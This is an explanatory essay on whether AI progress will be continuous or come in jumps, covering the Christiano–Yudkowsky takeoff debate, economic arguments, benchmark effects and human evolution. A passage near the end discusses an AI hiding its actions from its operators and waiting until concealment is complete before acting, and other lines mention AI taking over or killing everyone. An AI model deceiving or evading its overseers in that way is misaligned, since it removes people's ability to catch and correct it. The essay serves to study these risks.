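# Will AI improve smoothly or in jumps? Whether economic optimisation makes AI progress continuous

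## What does it mean for AI progress to be continuous or discontinuous?

Researchers disagree about how AI will progress from present systems to much more capable ones. A common milestone is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, or to an economy transformed by AI. Those who expect continuous progress think each system will be only somewhat better than the last, so the world will have experience with moderately powerful AI before it has to deal with extremely powerful AI. Others expect a discontinuity, in which a single advance could skip most of the intermediate systems. The two sides disagree more about what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligent machine than about what such a machine could do.

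### Where the dispute came from

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1966) gave the classic argument for an abrupt takeoff. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. This process need not be explosive, since each improvement might make the next one harder to find.

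In late 2008 the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated in a long series of blog posts whether generally intelligent AIs would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly, an event nicknamed "foom". Hanson expected something like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many people improving many technologies over decades and no single moment when the change happened. Yudkowsky expected the whole process to take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a history of the debate on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

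In February 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, took up the case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). He argued that a slightly worse version of a thing is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the slightly worse AI first, and it will already change the world a great deal. Human evolution was a difficult case for this view, because a modest change to an ape's brain seems to have produced science and spaceflight. His reply, which can be called the optimisation argument, was that evolution was not selecting apes for science, whereas companies building AI will work directly on its usefulness, and qualities that people work on directly tend to improve smoothly.

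In September 2021 Yudkowsky went through that essay almost line by line, and he and Christiano then debated it in a chat channel without reaching agreement (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Yudkowsky's main objection was that a precursor with 95% of the technology might have far less than 10% of the impact. Christiano thought gradual progress was more likely, but he still gave a fast takeoff about one chance in three.

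### Three meanings of "sudden"

People use "sudden" to mean different things. A quantity can jump above its trend when one invention raises it far beyond what earlier progress would have predicted. It can start growing faster without such a jump. Or it can grow a lot within a few years, whatever the shape of the curve.

The land speed record is a fair example of a trend that steepened without a clear jump. AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies for hints about AI, reports in *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) that the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 mph a year just after the first jet-propelled vehicle. Measured against a single linear trend through all the records, no run came more than ten years early, but dividing the history into several linear trends does reveal jumps of 12 to 25 years. The airspeed record had both a jump and a change of slope. In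 1956 the Fairey Delta 2 set a record 19 years ahead of trend, and average growth rose from 16 to 129 mph a year.

Progress can be continuous and still fast enough that most people would call it sudden. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, another Astral Codex Ten essay, compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, where no point is much higher than the point a millimetre away but the slope is too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The essay discusses a model by the researcher Tom Davidson in which progress is continuous. He predicted that AI would go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, and that significantly superhuman systems would follow within another year.

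"Slow takeoff" became the common name for smooth progress, but the forum post *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a smooth takeoff may well finish at an earlier date. This is because useful AI would help researchers develop further AI throughout, whereas if progress came in one late leap, they would have little such help until near the end. *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* prefers "continuous" for a similar reason, and defines it as development roughly in line with what past progress would suggest. That definition also rules out a single project jumping far ahead of all others, which is strictly a further claim, since a whole industry could jump together.

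The philosopher Nick Bostrom, by contrast, classified takeoffs only by how long they last. His slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, his moderate one months or years, and his fast one minutes to days. A takeoff spread over several years could be "slow" for Christiano and "moderate" for Bostrom. One commenter on the post about terminology suggested replacing paired adjectives like "slow" and "fast" with a start point, an end point and the time between them, which seems right where people are willing to do it.

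### How to measure a jump

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early an advance arrived. Suppose a metric stands at 600 and has been gaining 2 units a year, and five years later a new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, that gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years, so the development came 95 years early. AI Impacts counts 10 to 100 years as a moderate discontinuity and anything above that as a large one. It calls a discontinuity robust if the old trend was regular enough for the new point to stand clearly outside it, which it judges by eye.

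The result also depends on the choice of trend. If one reads the same history as compound growth of a third of a per cent a year, 800 arrives about 81 years early instead of 95, a small difference. For the *Great Eastern*, a giant civilian ship of the nineteenth century, the choice changes the conclusion. Using Royal Navy ships of the line as a proxy for large ships generally, AI Impacts put her around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, in which the growth rate itself keeps rising.

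When jumps are measured in years of progress, a metric that is already improving quickly needs a larger gain to show a discontinuity. The metric in the worked example had been improving so slowly that a gain of one third equalled almost a century of progress. A metric that already doubles every year would have to rise about a thousandfold at once to show a jump of ten years. AI could therefore improve in steps that feel drastic to everyone living through them and still count as continuous on this measure.

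AI Impacts also excludes the moment when a metric first rises above zero. The first Xootr scooter, for example, raised the number of Xootr scooters from zero to one, which counts as infinitely many years of progress but is unimportant. One objection is that this excludes the case people fear, an AI with an ability that no machine had before. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* argues that any new ability important enough to worry about should also move some broader metric that already existed, such as the ability to turn resources into profit. That is plausible for commercial abilities, but less reassuring if the broader metric moves only when the ability comes into use.

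### Inputs, capability and impact

This calculation depends on what is measured, and reasonable measures can give very different results. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of earlier explosives in energy released per unit of weight. It is not clear that they were any advance in cost-effectiveness, though AI Impacts regards its evidence on that as weak.

It helps to distinguish three kinds of metric for AI progress. Inputs are what developers put in, chiefly money, researchers and compute (the amount of calculation used to train or run a system). Capability is what the system can do, which researchers usually measure with test scores. Impact is what changes in the world, such as economic output or military power. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish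 technical capability, operational deployment and societal transformation. They attribute a good part of the disagreement over AGI dates to forecasters having different targets in mind, although people who agree on definitions and look at the same data still differ widely.

Smooth progress on one kind of metric does not guarantee smooth progress on another. Yudkowsky's example is AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which he says added only a little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go performance. Capability can also grow at a steady rate while its impact jumps. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a thought experiment in which an AI's effective IQ triples every year. Somebody publishes a minor paper about a benchmark in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and all of society changes in the year it goes from 66 to 200.

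Impact can also lag behind capability. Yudkowsky pointed out that designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day achieves little when nearly all the delay comes from approval and production. Economic output might therefore grow smoothly even when AI capabilities jump, and it might also jump after test scores have risen smoothly. A claim that AI progress is continuous is incomplete unless it specifies a metric.

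### Christiano's test

Christiano defined the speed of a takeoff by world output. He called a takeoff slow if output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year, and fast if no such four-year doubling comes first.

An economy that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, and one that doubles in one year grows 100%. The essay puts present growth at about 3% a year, which would double the world economy in a little over 23 years; Astral Codex Ten says about 25. Four years of 3% growth add less than 13% to world output. Christiano extends the pattern to longer intervals, so an eight-year doubling (about 9% a year) should also come before a two-year doubling (about 41%). He rejects the picture in which growth goes from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period of around 30% in between.

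| World output doubles in | Annual growth needed |
|---|---|
| 23 years (roughly the present pace) | 3% |
| 8 years | 9% |
| 4 years | 19% |
| 2 years | 41% |
| 1 year | 100% |

"Slow" here means that the world economy grows at six times its recent rate for four years and then faster still, which would be an upheaval by any historical standard. A fast takeoff would be even stranger, judging by the record of economic growth. Kokotajlo, writing for AI Impacts, searched estimates of gross world product for any period in which output doubled without an earlier doubling that took at most four times as long. He found one apparent case, between 4000 and 3000 BC, and a second probable one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The estimates for those periods are sparse, so neither case is strong evidence. Nothing since then qualifies, including the industrial revolution.

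Yudkowsky objected more to the terms of the test than to its numbers. In his main scenario, growth stays at about 5% a year until an AI kills everyone, so no economist ever records a year of 3,000% growth. If the AI's conversion of the solar system counts as output, he was happy to say that no four-year doubling would come first. So he and Christiano could agree on what the test measures and still disagree about whether output is worth watching.

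*A slow takeoff might still look fast* raises another difficulty by dividing the economy into a part driven by AI and everything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that the AI part is 1% of world output and grows tenfold every year, while the rest grows at 3%. Total output rises by 12% in the first year, 83% in the second and 440% in the third. Because there is no four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling, this is a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition. Yet both parts of the economy stayed on trend. If the AI part triples each year instead, the takeoff is slow. The test therefore depends on how steep the AI trend is as well as whether it breaks, so a fast takeoff by this definition would not by itself show that anyone had made a discontinuous discovery.

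### Warning time and decisive leads

People care whether AI progress is continuous largely because it affects how much warning they will get. In a slow takeoff, it becomes obvious that AI is causing enormous change before the most dangerous systems exist. Researchers can test AIs slightly below human level and learn from the failures, and governments have time to act, however imperfectly. In a fast takeoff, most people still think powerful AI is decades off when it arrives, and any method for controlling it has to work without a trial run. People who expect a slow takeoff therefore have reason to invest in institutions that can steer a stream of new technologies, while those who expect a fast one have reason to get the technical details right beforehand.

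However, the amount of warning also depends on calendar time. If AI progressed smoothly from useful assistants to superhuman systems in a few months, legislators would be about as little able to respond as they would be to a jump. Sarma and colleagues conclude that annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities appear in the late 2020s. They want frequent tracking of several indicators at once, using methods that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends.

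The other concern is whether one company or government could gain a decisive lead over everyone else. AI Impacts says that this outcome, like a single all-important moment of deployment, arguably requires a large discontinuity. Without one, a project whose rivals are close behind would not suddenly find itself far ahead. But a steep trend can also produce a large lead. A rival six months behind has about 70% of the leader's capability if capability doubles every year, but less than 2% if it doubles every month.

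## Why would investment and competition make progress smooth?

The economic case for smooth progress is that somebody will nearly always think it worth building a system slightly weaker than the leading one. Without that investment, the leading company would have no rival six months behind it. The argument applies equally to other products, such as washing machines, so its strength for AI depends on whether AI development meets certain conditions.

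### Why a weaker version comes first

Christiano makes his claim about slightly worse versions for most things, not all, and only when many people are trying to build the thing and the worse version is almost as good. To adapt an example from AI Impacts, a boat with 95% of the range needed to reach the next island fails the last condition, because it is not almost as good as one that gets there. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism*, a guide to the 2021 debates between Christiano, Yudkowsky and others, quotes his full wording. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works.)

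A new technology changes much less when a good precursor already exists. AI Impacts uses the example of an audio player to answer the argument that the first AGI could become a huge workforce within days because software can be copied onto millions of machines at almost no cost. A better audio player can also spread to every computer, but those computers already have a slightly inferior one, so little changes and people switch gradually. Human-level software would be different if it appeared long before anything nearly as good, but then the jump would already have happened when someone wrote the software, and copying would only amplify it.

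Christiano's essay also argues that if a project can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would almost certainly have been worthwhile for someone to raise half as much and train an AI that merely transformed the world, because that investor would have had six months of enormous profits. If X is $100 billion, for illustration, the earlier investor puts in $50 billion and has half a year to earn it back, which requires profits at a rate of $100 billion a year. Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (August 2026) that the AI company Anthropic was taking in money at a rate of more than $65 billion a year by the end of July. That is revenue, not profit, but it makes the required profit seem less far-fetched for a system that is by assumption transforming the world.

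By the same reasoning, six months before the $50 billion project, somebody should have been willing to spend $25 billion on something even weaker, and before that $12.5 billion. If investors think this way at every stage, nobody can leap from a small project to a world-changing one, because others will already have carried out the profitable projects in between.

Yudkowsky objected that this assumes what it needs to prove, because half the money buys roughly half the result only if there is no threshold between the two and the developers can get the weaker system to do what they want. He accepted that a company might earn good money from a superhuman translator for six months, but saw no reason why that would make whatever came next less abrupt.

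Heavy investment may also smooth progress by putting more people to work. In *Potential gears level explanations of smooth progress*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt gives the example of an aircraft, where engineers improve many parts at once and good and bad luck tend to cancel out. Many small discoveries would have the same effect, even if they all improved one part. If discoveries of equal size arrive at random and a field makes an average of four a year, its annual progress will typically differ from the average by about half. With a hundred a year, it will differ by about a tenth. Greenblatt is not sure how far this applies to AI, since the systems have fairly uniform designs and, in his view, relatively few advances have mattered much. The hardware and code that developers use for training offer more places for small improvements.

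### Paying to cross a threshold

The boat that cannot quite reach the island looks like a counterexample, but AI Impacts answers it with a thought experiment about guns. In it, guns become a hundred times more useful once their bullets exceed 500 metres per second, extra speed is otherwise worth little, and current guns fire bullets at only 100 metres per second. A maker who knows about the threshold can charge up to a hundred times the ordinary price for a gun that passes it, and will therefore accept nearly a hundred times the ordinary cost. This undercuts the seemingly obvious conclusion that the first such gun would bring a sudden gain.

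The table gives invented costs for a fast gun, which fall gradually as engineering improves. An ordinary gun costs 1 unit and gives 1 unit of value.

| Cost of a 500 m/s gun | Its value | Value per unit of cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 0.5 | Nobody makes one |
| 95 | 100 | 1.05 | The first ones go on sale |
| 50 | 100 | 2 | Fast guns are the better buy |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | Ordinary guns are obsolete |

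When the first fast gun goes on sale, bullet speed rises fivefold. If it had been rising by 5 m/s a year, this is eighty years of progress at once. But value for money rises by only 5%, because the much better gun also has a much higher price. The large gains in value for money come later, as the cost falls. AI Impacts says this argument is theoretical and that it does not know how well the evidence supports it, though nuclear weapons appear to fit.

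The argument predicts smooth progress in value for money, but not in raw capability. Where crossing a threshold is valuable, it predicts a jump in capability, because people will strain to cross it as early as they can afford to. Value for money would also jump if the cost of a fast gun fell straight from 200 to 10, which could happen if an invention surprised everyone or if nobody had been looking for one.

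For AI, the equivalent of the expensive gun is a system that needs a vast amount of compute to do something valuable. Christiano expects general intelligence to arrive in roughly this way. If generality is very useful, designers will accept slower and more expensive systems to get it, so the first general systems should be weak in other respects. Yudkowsky found this quite plausible, but he thought it proved little about what would happen next. Once a weak general system exists and has excited people, somebody can use a hundred times as much compute on it, and the argument doesn't require the next stage to take years.

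How reassuring this kind of smoothness is depends on what one fears. A bullet fired at 500 m/s is just as dangerous to the person it hits when the gun was expensive. High cost does limit numbers, though only while the cost stays high. An army with 9,500 units to spend could buy 9,500 ordinary guns but only 100 fast ones. Similarly, a government would probably find one extremely expensive AI system easier to deal with than a million cheap copies.

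### Does AI development meet the conditions?

The economic argument for smooth progress holds only if investors can foresee the payoff, keep enough of it to cover their costs, and raise spending in small steps. Rivals must also be close behind the leader, and people must already have made the easy gains, leaving no large improvement that is easy to find.

AI does attract a lot of money. *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) put the four companies' planned capital spending 77% above the previous $410 billion. Amazon has since raised its plans to about $220 billion (*Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year*, Fortune, July 2026), and Google's parent company has raised its plans to $195–205 billion (*Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, SiliconANGLE, July 2026). Capital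 spending pays for serving customers as well as for research, so these sums overstate what goes into better AI. Still, in 2021 Christiano put research spending at around $10 billion a year for AI and $100 billion for computer hardware, and he correctly predicted rapid growth.

It is easier to predict that AI will be profitable than which kind will be. Yudkowsky borrowed an idea from the investor Peter Thiel, who calls something a secret if people could discover it but few have. In 1903 the world was spending a great deal on transport but very little on the Wright brothers' approach. Yudkowsky thinks one group could similarly spend $1 billion on the path that leads to AGI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it. Christiano seems to accept that secrets exist but think they are rare, especially in competitive industries. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* suggests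 that the Wrights could find one because so few people were working on powered flight and there was not much money in being first. Many people are working on AI, and there is a lot of money in being first.

Start-ups are a natural test, since every founder is in effect betting on a secret, but the evidence from them is mixed. Elon Musk has founded several very successful companies, which would be odd if success were mostly luck. But Holden Karnofsky, who took part in the debates, observed that Thiel himself has backed many companies with grand plans and that these have generally achieved much less than their founders hoped. Rob Bensinger, another participant, pointed out that even a perfectly efficient market can fail to anticipate a fact of nature that nobody has discovered.

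The people closest to the AI market have misjudged it too. *It surprised us* (Clubic, May 2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that revenue and usage grew at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter of 2026. The company had planned its capacity for growth of ten times a year. Over one quarter, the actual rate means roughly tripling, while the planned rate means growing by about 78%. If Anthropic could not foresee its own sales three months ahead, it seems unwise to assume that investors will foresee every valuable threshold.

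Anthropic's revenue does show that developers can keep a good part of the payoff, but Yudkowsky noted that when several firms sell similar AI, they may earn much less than the value their customers receive. The argument's conditions therefore start to conflict, because it relies on close rivals to build every intermediate system, and close rivals also drive down the profits that were supposed to pay for those systems. An investor who expects six months of enormous profits is assuming that no rival will match the developer during that time.

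Christiano said in 2021 that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its entire history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Total spending has risen fast, doubling about every fifteen months, but this growth of 77% a year is much slower than the jump he described. Larger steps are possible within a single line of research. Progress can be very quick when a problem that has occupied one programmer suddenly gets a large team, which is how Christiano explains AlphaGo.

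Rivals have similar budgets, with Amazon's and Alphabet's spending plans within about a tenth of each other, but equal budgets do not guarantee equal products. Yudkowsky's example was chip manufacturing, where competitors investing billions had not matched the advantage of the Taiwanese company TSMC. Christiano expected such leads to wear away. In 2021 he thought the chip designer Nvidia could sell its processors at about a tenfold markup because of its lead, and he guessed that the lead would not last. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, August 2026) reported results that are hard to square with this guess. Revenue is not the same as markup, but such figures would be surprising if Nvidia's rivals had quickly caught up.

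It is hardest to judge whether the easy gains have already been made. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes an imaginary company that designs brilliant products but forgot to set up a sales department. When it finally opens one, sales go from almost nothing to millions, and an outsider might think the company's abilities had suddenly improved. A firm that cared about profit would not have left such a gain untouched for years.

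A commenter on another essay by Greenblatt, *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, suggests that the first few inventions in a field tend to make a large difference and later ones a smaller one. The first aircraft that could fly more than a few kilometres were a large advance, whereas this year's airliner is only modestly better than last year's. If AI is already mature, a jump might still come from large companies suddenly deciding to invest heavily in it, but the commenter asks why they would not have done so earlier. At present levels of spending, a jump from this cause looks less likely than it did in 2021.

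People may still have overlooked a better method. Christiano counted papers with surprisingly large effects, and laboratories that failed to scale up their models, as evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but he thought he saw significantly more evidence against it.

The argument also doesn't apply to qualities that no one is paying for. AI Impacts excludes such metrics from its claim that jumps are rare, and gives the example of eight-foot marshmallow unicorns, whose number might rise sharply if a rich person took an interest. A more serious example is an AI's ability to hide what it is doing from its operators, which customers are not asking for. The AI's behaviour could change suddenly even if this ability improved gradually. Yudkowsky argued that an AI able to conceal 95% of the meaning of its actions would have reason to do nothing suspicious, because the operators would catch it, while one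 able to conceal everything could act.

### Bitcoin, Amazon and the missing precursors

Yudkowsky used examples from business to support his objection that precursors can have most of the technology but little of the impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency that came out a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and handled 10% as many transactions. He also could not name a forerunner of Amazon that shared nearly all of Jeff Bezos's ideas and is worth a tenth as much as Amazon today. He had trouble thinking of any clear case where such a precursor had even a tenth of its successor's impact.

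AI progress could jump if the last ingredient makes all the others work. For example, an AI system may be useless until its developers learn a particular training technique. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but he did not expect it to happen to the best projects in a field, because their developers have already found the easy improvements.

Yudkowsky also had an economic explanation for Bitcoin. The authorities had already made e-gold, an earlier digital currency, illegal, so a 10% better version would have achieved nothing. To succeed, a design had to get round the regulators altogether. He suspects that in much of the economy, small improvements now fail and only those large enough to bypass the rules succeed. If so, the law has created a threshold for many products like that of the 500 m/s gun. The gun argument would then apply to them too, but only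 if somebody foresaw what lay beyond the threshold, and few people did with Bitcoin.

A defender of gradual progress could answer that Bitcoin and Amazon each had a small precursor, which was the same enterprise some years earlier. Bitcoin had all its ideas at launch but almost no users. Amazon began as an online bookshop and took decades to reach its present size. Anyone watching Bitcoin's transactions or Amazon's sales would have had plenty of notice.

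Market value is also a poor guide to how good a product is. Buyers and sellers go where other buyers and sellers already are, so a shop almost as good as Amazon might get hardly any of the trade. Value to customers can therefore rise smoothly while one firm takes nearly all the trade. This seems a fair answer for online shopping, but it is less reassuring for AI because, on this account, a small technical lead can decide who wins.

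Selection is also a problem, because Bitcoin and Amazon are examples chosen for having worked well. Christiano said he would be surprised if $X of research produced something worth much more than $X, but not if an example chosen this way returned tenfold. He added that Bitcoin was small even compared with the AI of 2021. Yudkowsky allowed that whole industries sometimes make money on the way to their most important product, even when no single company built most of Amazon and earned a tenth as much. He still expected the decisive AI to be a prototype that might come from outside the main area of investment.

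The two men tried to turn this into a bet about Codex, a code-writing program OpenAI released in 2021, but did not agree on terms. Christiano roughly guessed that its value would quickly reach something under $10 million a year and then double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two years.

Doubling every year from $10 million in 2021 would give $320 million in 2026. If even 1% of Anthropic's revenue comes from coding, its coding revenue alone is already more than double this figure. Growth can far exceed a forecast and still be smooth, so this does not settle the argument in Yudkowsky's favour. But anyone who planned around Christiano's curve would have badly underestimated the growth.

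### Researchers also smooth the scores

Much of the evidence for smooth progress in AI comes from benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare their systems. In *Researcher incentives cause smoother progress on benchmarks*, Greenblatt argues that some of that smoothness comes from when researchers choose to stop improving a method. They need to beat the existing record to publish a notable result, but after that they have much less reason to find out how far their method could go.

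Greenblatt's example is batch normalisation, a technique that keeps the signals inside a neural network on a steady scale during training. The paper that introduced it lowered the record error rate on ImageNet, a test of recognising objects in photographs, from 4.94% to 4.82%. (An error here means the right label was not among the system's five best guesses.) This cut errors by less than 3%, which would look like an ordinary small step on a chart. Greenblatt says that removing batch normalisation from current systems would greatly harm their performance, even if their developers then retuned them. He thinks the researchers probably stopped improving their system once they had the record. Researchers can sometimes beat a record by a large margin with little effort, and he thinks this happened with ResNet, a later network design, but he regards it as uncommon.

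If Greenblatt is right, a smooth benchmark curve may hide some large discoveries, and a developer with a reason to push a new method to its limit, such as a company racing to build the most capable system, could get the full gain at once. Two commenters on the essay were not persuaded that this matters much. One saw little difference between the incentives behind benchmark records and those that will produce AGI, since in both cases many people will work hard for tiny improvements on whatever they are trying to measure. The other thought that researchers' habits add points to the curve but do little to change the chance of a jump just before AGI.

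The scale of a benchmark can also create or hide a jump. *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* argues that most scores have no natural units, so the shape of a curve depends on how much weight the test gives to each bit of progress. Suppose a test has 100 questions and a model's underlying ability grows at a steady rate. If the questions are spread evenly from easy to hard, the score rises steadily. If 60 of them are about equally difficult, the score rises sharply when the model reaches that level and then slows down again, even though the model's ability is growing at the same rate throughout.

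Money and compute have natural units, and they are closer to what the economic argument is about. Christiano suggested taking a fixed task and measuring how quickly the compute it requires falls, or holding spending fixed and tracking the quality of the output. Yudkowsky thought the first would be a cool thing to measure but not obviously relevant to anything important. A measure like that would have been quite relevant in the gun example, because anyone who kept an estimate of what a 500 m/s gun would cost could have seen the estimate fall for years before the first one went on sale.

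## What does the evolution of human intelligence show?

Human intelligence is the hardest case for anyone who expects AI to improve smoothly. The forum post *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* gives the usual argument for a jump. Our ape-like ancestors were no more capable than chimpanzees, yet within a geologically short time their descendants developed language, art and science and came to dominate the world. If a modest change to an ape's brain could do that, a modest change to an AI system might do something similar.

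### Similar brains, different results

The human and chimpanzee lines have been separate for roughly six or seven million years, only about 1% of the time that animals have had nervous systems. In *The Human Brain in Numbers* (2009), the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel reports about 86 billion neurons in the human brain and estimates about 28 billion in a chimpanzee's. She also finds that the human brain has roughly as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its size, so it seems to be a larger version of the usual primate brain. Yet there are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand wild chimpanzees, and no chimpanzee has made anything more complicated than a simple tool.

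A threefold difference is small in computing. A developer that quadruples its compute every year will triple it in under ten months. Christiano himself wrote that if evolution had been selecting largely for technological ability, the comparison would suggest that tripling an AI's compute and making a few small adjustments could radically expand its power.

The change looks less abrupt if one includes the extinct species in between. The figures below are rough averages.

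| Species | When it lived | Brain volume |
|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | Today | 400 cm³ |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 3.9 to 2.9 million years ago | 450 cm³ |
| *Homo habilis* | 2.4 to 1.4 million years ago | 600 cm³ |
| *Homo erectus* | 1.9 million to about 100,000 years ago | 900 cm³ |
| *Homo sapiens* | From about 300,000 years ago | 1,350 cm³ |

Human brains grew over more than two million years, but their effect on the world did not grow at the same pace. *Homo erectus* made hand axes and spread from Africa as far as Indonesia, but went well over a million years without farming or cities. *Homo sapiens* has lived without farming for about 96% of its history. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky used *Homo erectus* to argue against the claim that a slightly worse AI will come first and have almost as much impact. Evolution did produce a slightly worse human first, and that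 human had far less impact than modern humans.

### What evolution was selecting for

Christiano replies that the jump happened in a quality that evolution was not selecting for. Chimpanzees evolved to survive and reproduce as chimpanzees, and the skills this takes overlap only partly with those needed to make technology, do science or accumulate culture. Without some overlap, humans would never have evolved. But because the overlap is only partial, there may have been simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at science while doing little to help them survive or reproduce.

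Christiano gives two reasons why evolution would fail to select for such a valuable ability. Evolution does not select for skills that will matter only to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who gain very little by passing knowledge to the next generation because most of the benefit goes to the group. The rewards for a skill can also change quickly as a species and its surroundings change, so evolution can start to select strongly for an ability that it did not select for before. Christiano says something like this often happens while developers train a single AI system, but he does not expect it to happen to AI research as a whole.

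On this account, evolution smoothly improves the narrow quality it selects for, but anything else can change abruptly. Technology can also change abruptly in ways its makers weren't aiming for. Electric cars are much quieter at low speed than the petrol cars they replace, although few manufacturers changed the engine to reduce noise. People will build AI to be useful, so Christiano expects its usefulness to improve smoothly, like a car's price or range.

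He adds that the more likely this explanation seemed beforehand, the less anyone can learn about intelligence from the human case. To use invented figures, suppose someone gives a 20% chance to the view that intelligence by its nature arrives in jumps, which would have made the human jump certain. If they think evolution would otherwise have had a 50% chance of producing the jump as a side effect, seeing it should raise their 20% only to 33%. If they put that chance at 10%, their 20% should rise to 71%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how surprising the human jump would be if intelligence were an ordinary technology.

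Selection for usefulness is also why Christiano expects general reasoning to appear earlier in AI than it did in evolution, and in a weaker form. In a 2018 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he pointed out that people once thought chess made full use of human intelligence, but a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play it better than any human. Science probably makes better use of a human brain than chess does, but nobody knows by how much. He thought it conceivable that a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, would be much better than humans at both.

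An AI at the "chimpanzee" stage would then be very different from a chimpanzee. Christiano thought it would almost certainly have been enough to give its owner a decisive advantage in the world of 2018. This makes a sudden change from useless to powerful AI less likely, but powerful AI could also arrive well before anything as capable as a human brain.

One can also argue for a jump by comparing humans with each other instead of with chimpanzees. An ordinary person's brain is about as large as the mathematician John von Neumann's, but the ordinary person is much worse at inventing things. Christiano thinks his reply still works here, but that it is weaker because evolution came closer to selecting for technological ability in humans than in chimpanzees.

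### Yudkowsky's answer

Yudkowsky thinks what evolution found matters more than what it was selecting for. Natural selection favoured brains that were good at chipping hand axes, making water pouches and outwitting other humans. Those brains could also learn the physics, chemistry, metallurgy and much else needed to build a nuclear power plant, though none of our ancestors had practised these subjects. Since evolution adds a fairly small number of genes at a time, he concludes that some modest change to a chimpanzee-like design must open up a huge range of new subjects at once.

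He accepts that the route might look different if somebody selects for generality directly. The AI systems of 2021 already seemed odd by biological standards, since they covered a very wide range of subjects but were, in his view, less deeply general than a chimpanzee. He objects that Christiano removes the one known example of general intelligence from the evidence and then treats smooth progress as the default. He calls this an argument from ignorance, because Christiano doesn't describe a curve relating effort to ability and show why it should be smooth.

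The prediction about weak early generality did not reassure him much either. The first apes to think in a general way could not write code or do precise arithmetic, and they had no access to their own design. An AI might have all these advantages when it first becomes general, so it could reason less well than an early human and still be much more dangerous.

Yudkowsky seems right that the human case shows such a design exists, but it does not show that AI developers will find that design before they find less general ones that are useful enough to sell. His objection about the default applies to both sides. Christiano needs evidence that usefulness improves smoothly when people select for it, and Yudkowsky needs evidence that developers are taking a route similar to evolution's.

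### Would chimpanzees have gained from culture?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2020) tried to break Christiano's reply into claims to examine separately. He focused on culture, meaning the ability to learn from others and build on what they know, because a primitive form of culture is easier to picture than a primitive form of science. He gave a 50% chance that simple changes to chimpanzees or other animals would make them much better at accumulating culture, but only a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple but powerful changes to their AIs.

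Chimpanzees have good memories and decent social skills, but no animal has anything close to human language, not even parrots, which can form words. Ngo considered three possible explanations for this and stressed that his probabilities were very rough.

| Why other species lack advanced culture | Ngo's probability | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| It is not very useful without near-human general and social skills | 40% | Usefulness may jump once those skills exist |
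| It would be useful, but evolution does not select for it directly | 45% | Progress should be smoother if developers do select for it |
| It is too complex to evolve without those other skills | 15% | Some abilities may arrive quickly once their prerequisites exist |

Ngo supports the idea that culture needs other skills first with work on how faithfully animals copy each other. If each learner copies a technique correctly 90% of the time, it passes through an average of nine learners before one gets it wrong. At 95% the average is 19, and at 99% it is 99. Small improvements in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more valuable. A commenter objected that some techniques are easier to copy than others, so the number of techniques a species can pass on might still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that his argument was not conclusive, but he thought accurate copying matters more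 when one skill builds on another.

The view that evolution did not select for culture fits Christiano's reply best. Language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener has to worry about lies. Ngo noted that other kinds of cooperation have overcome similar problems, often by starting among relatives, which makes it odd that a very useful primitive culture never did. But he did not dismiss the explanation, because he found it quite plausible that chimpanzees bred for cultural skill over a few thousand years would acquire some.

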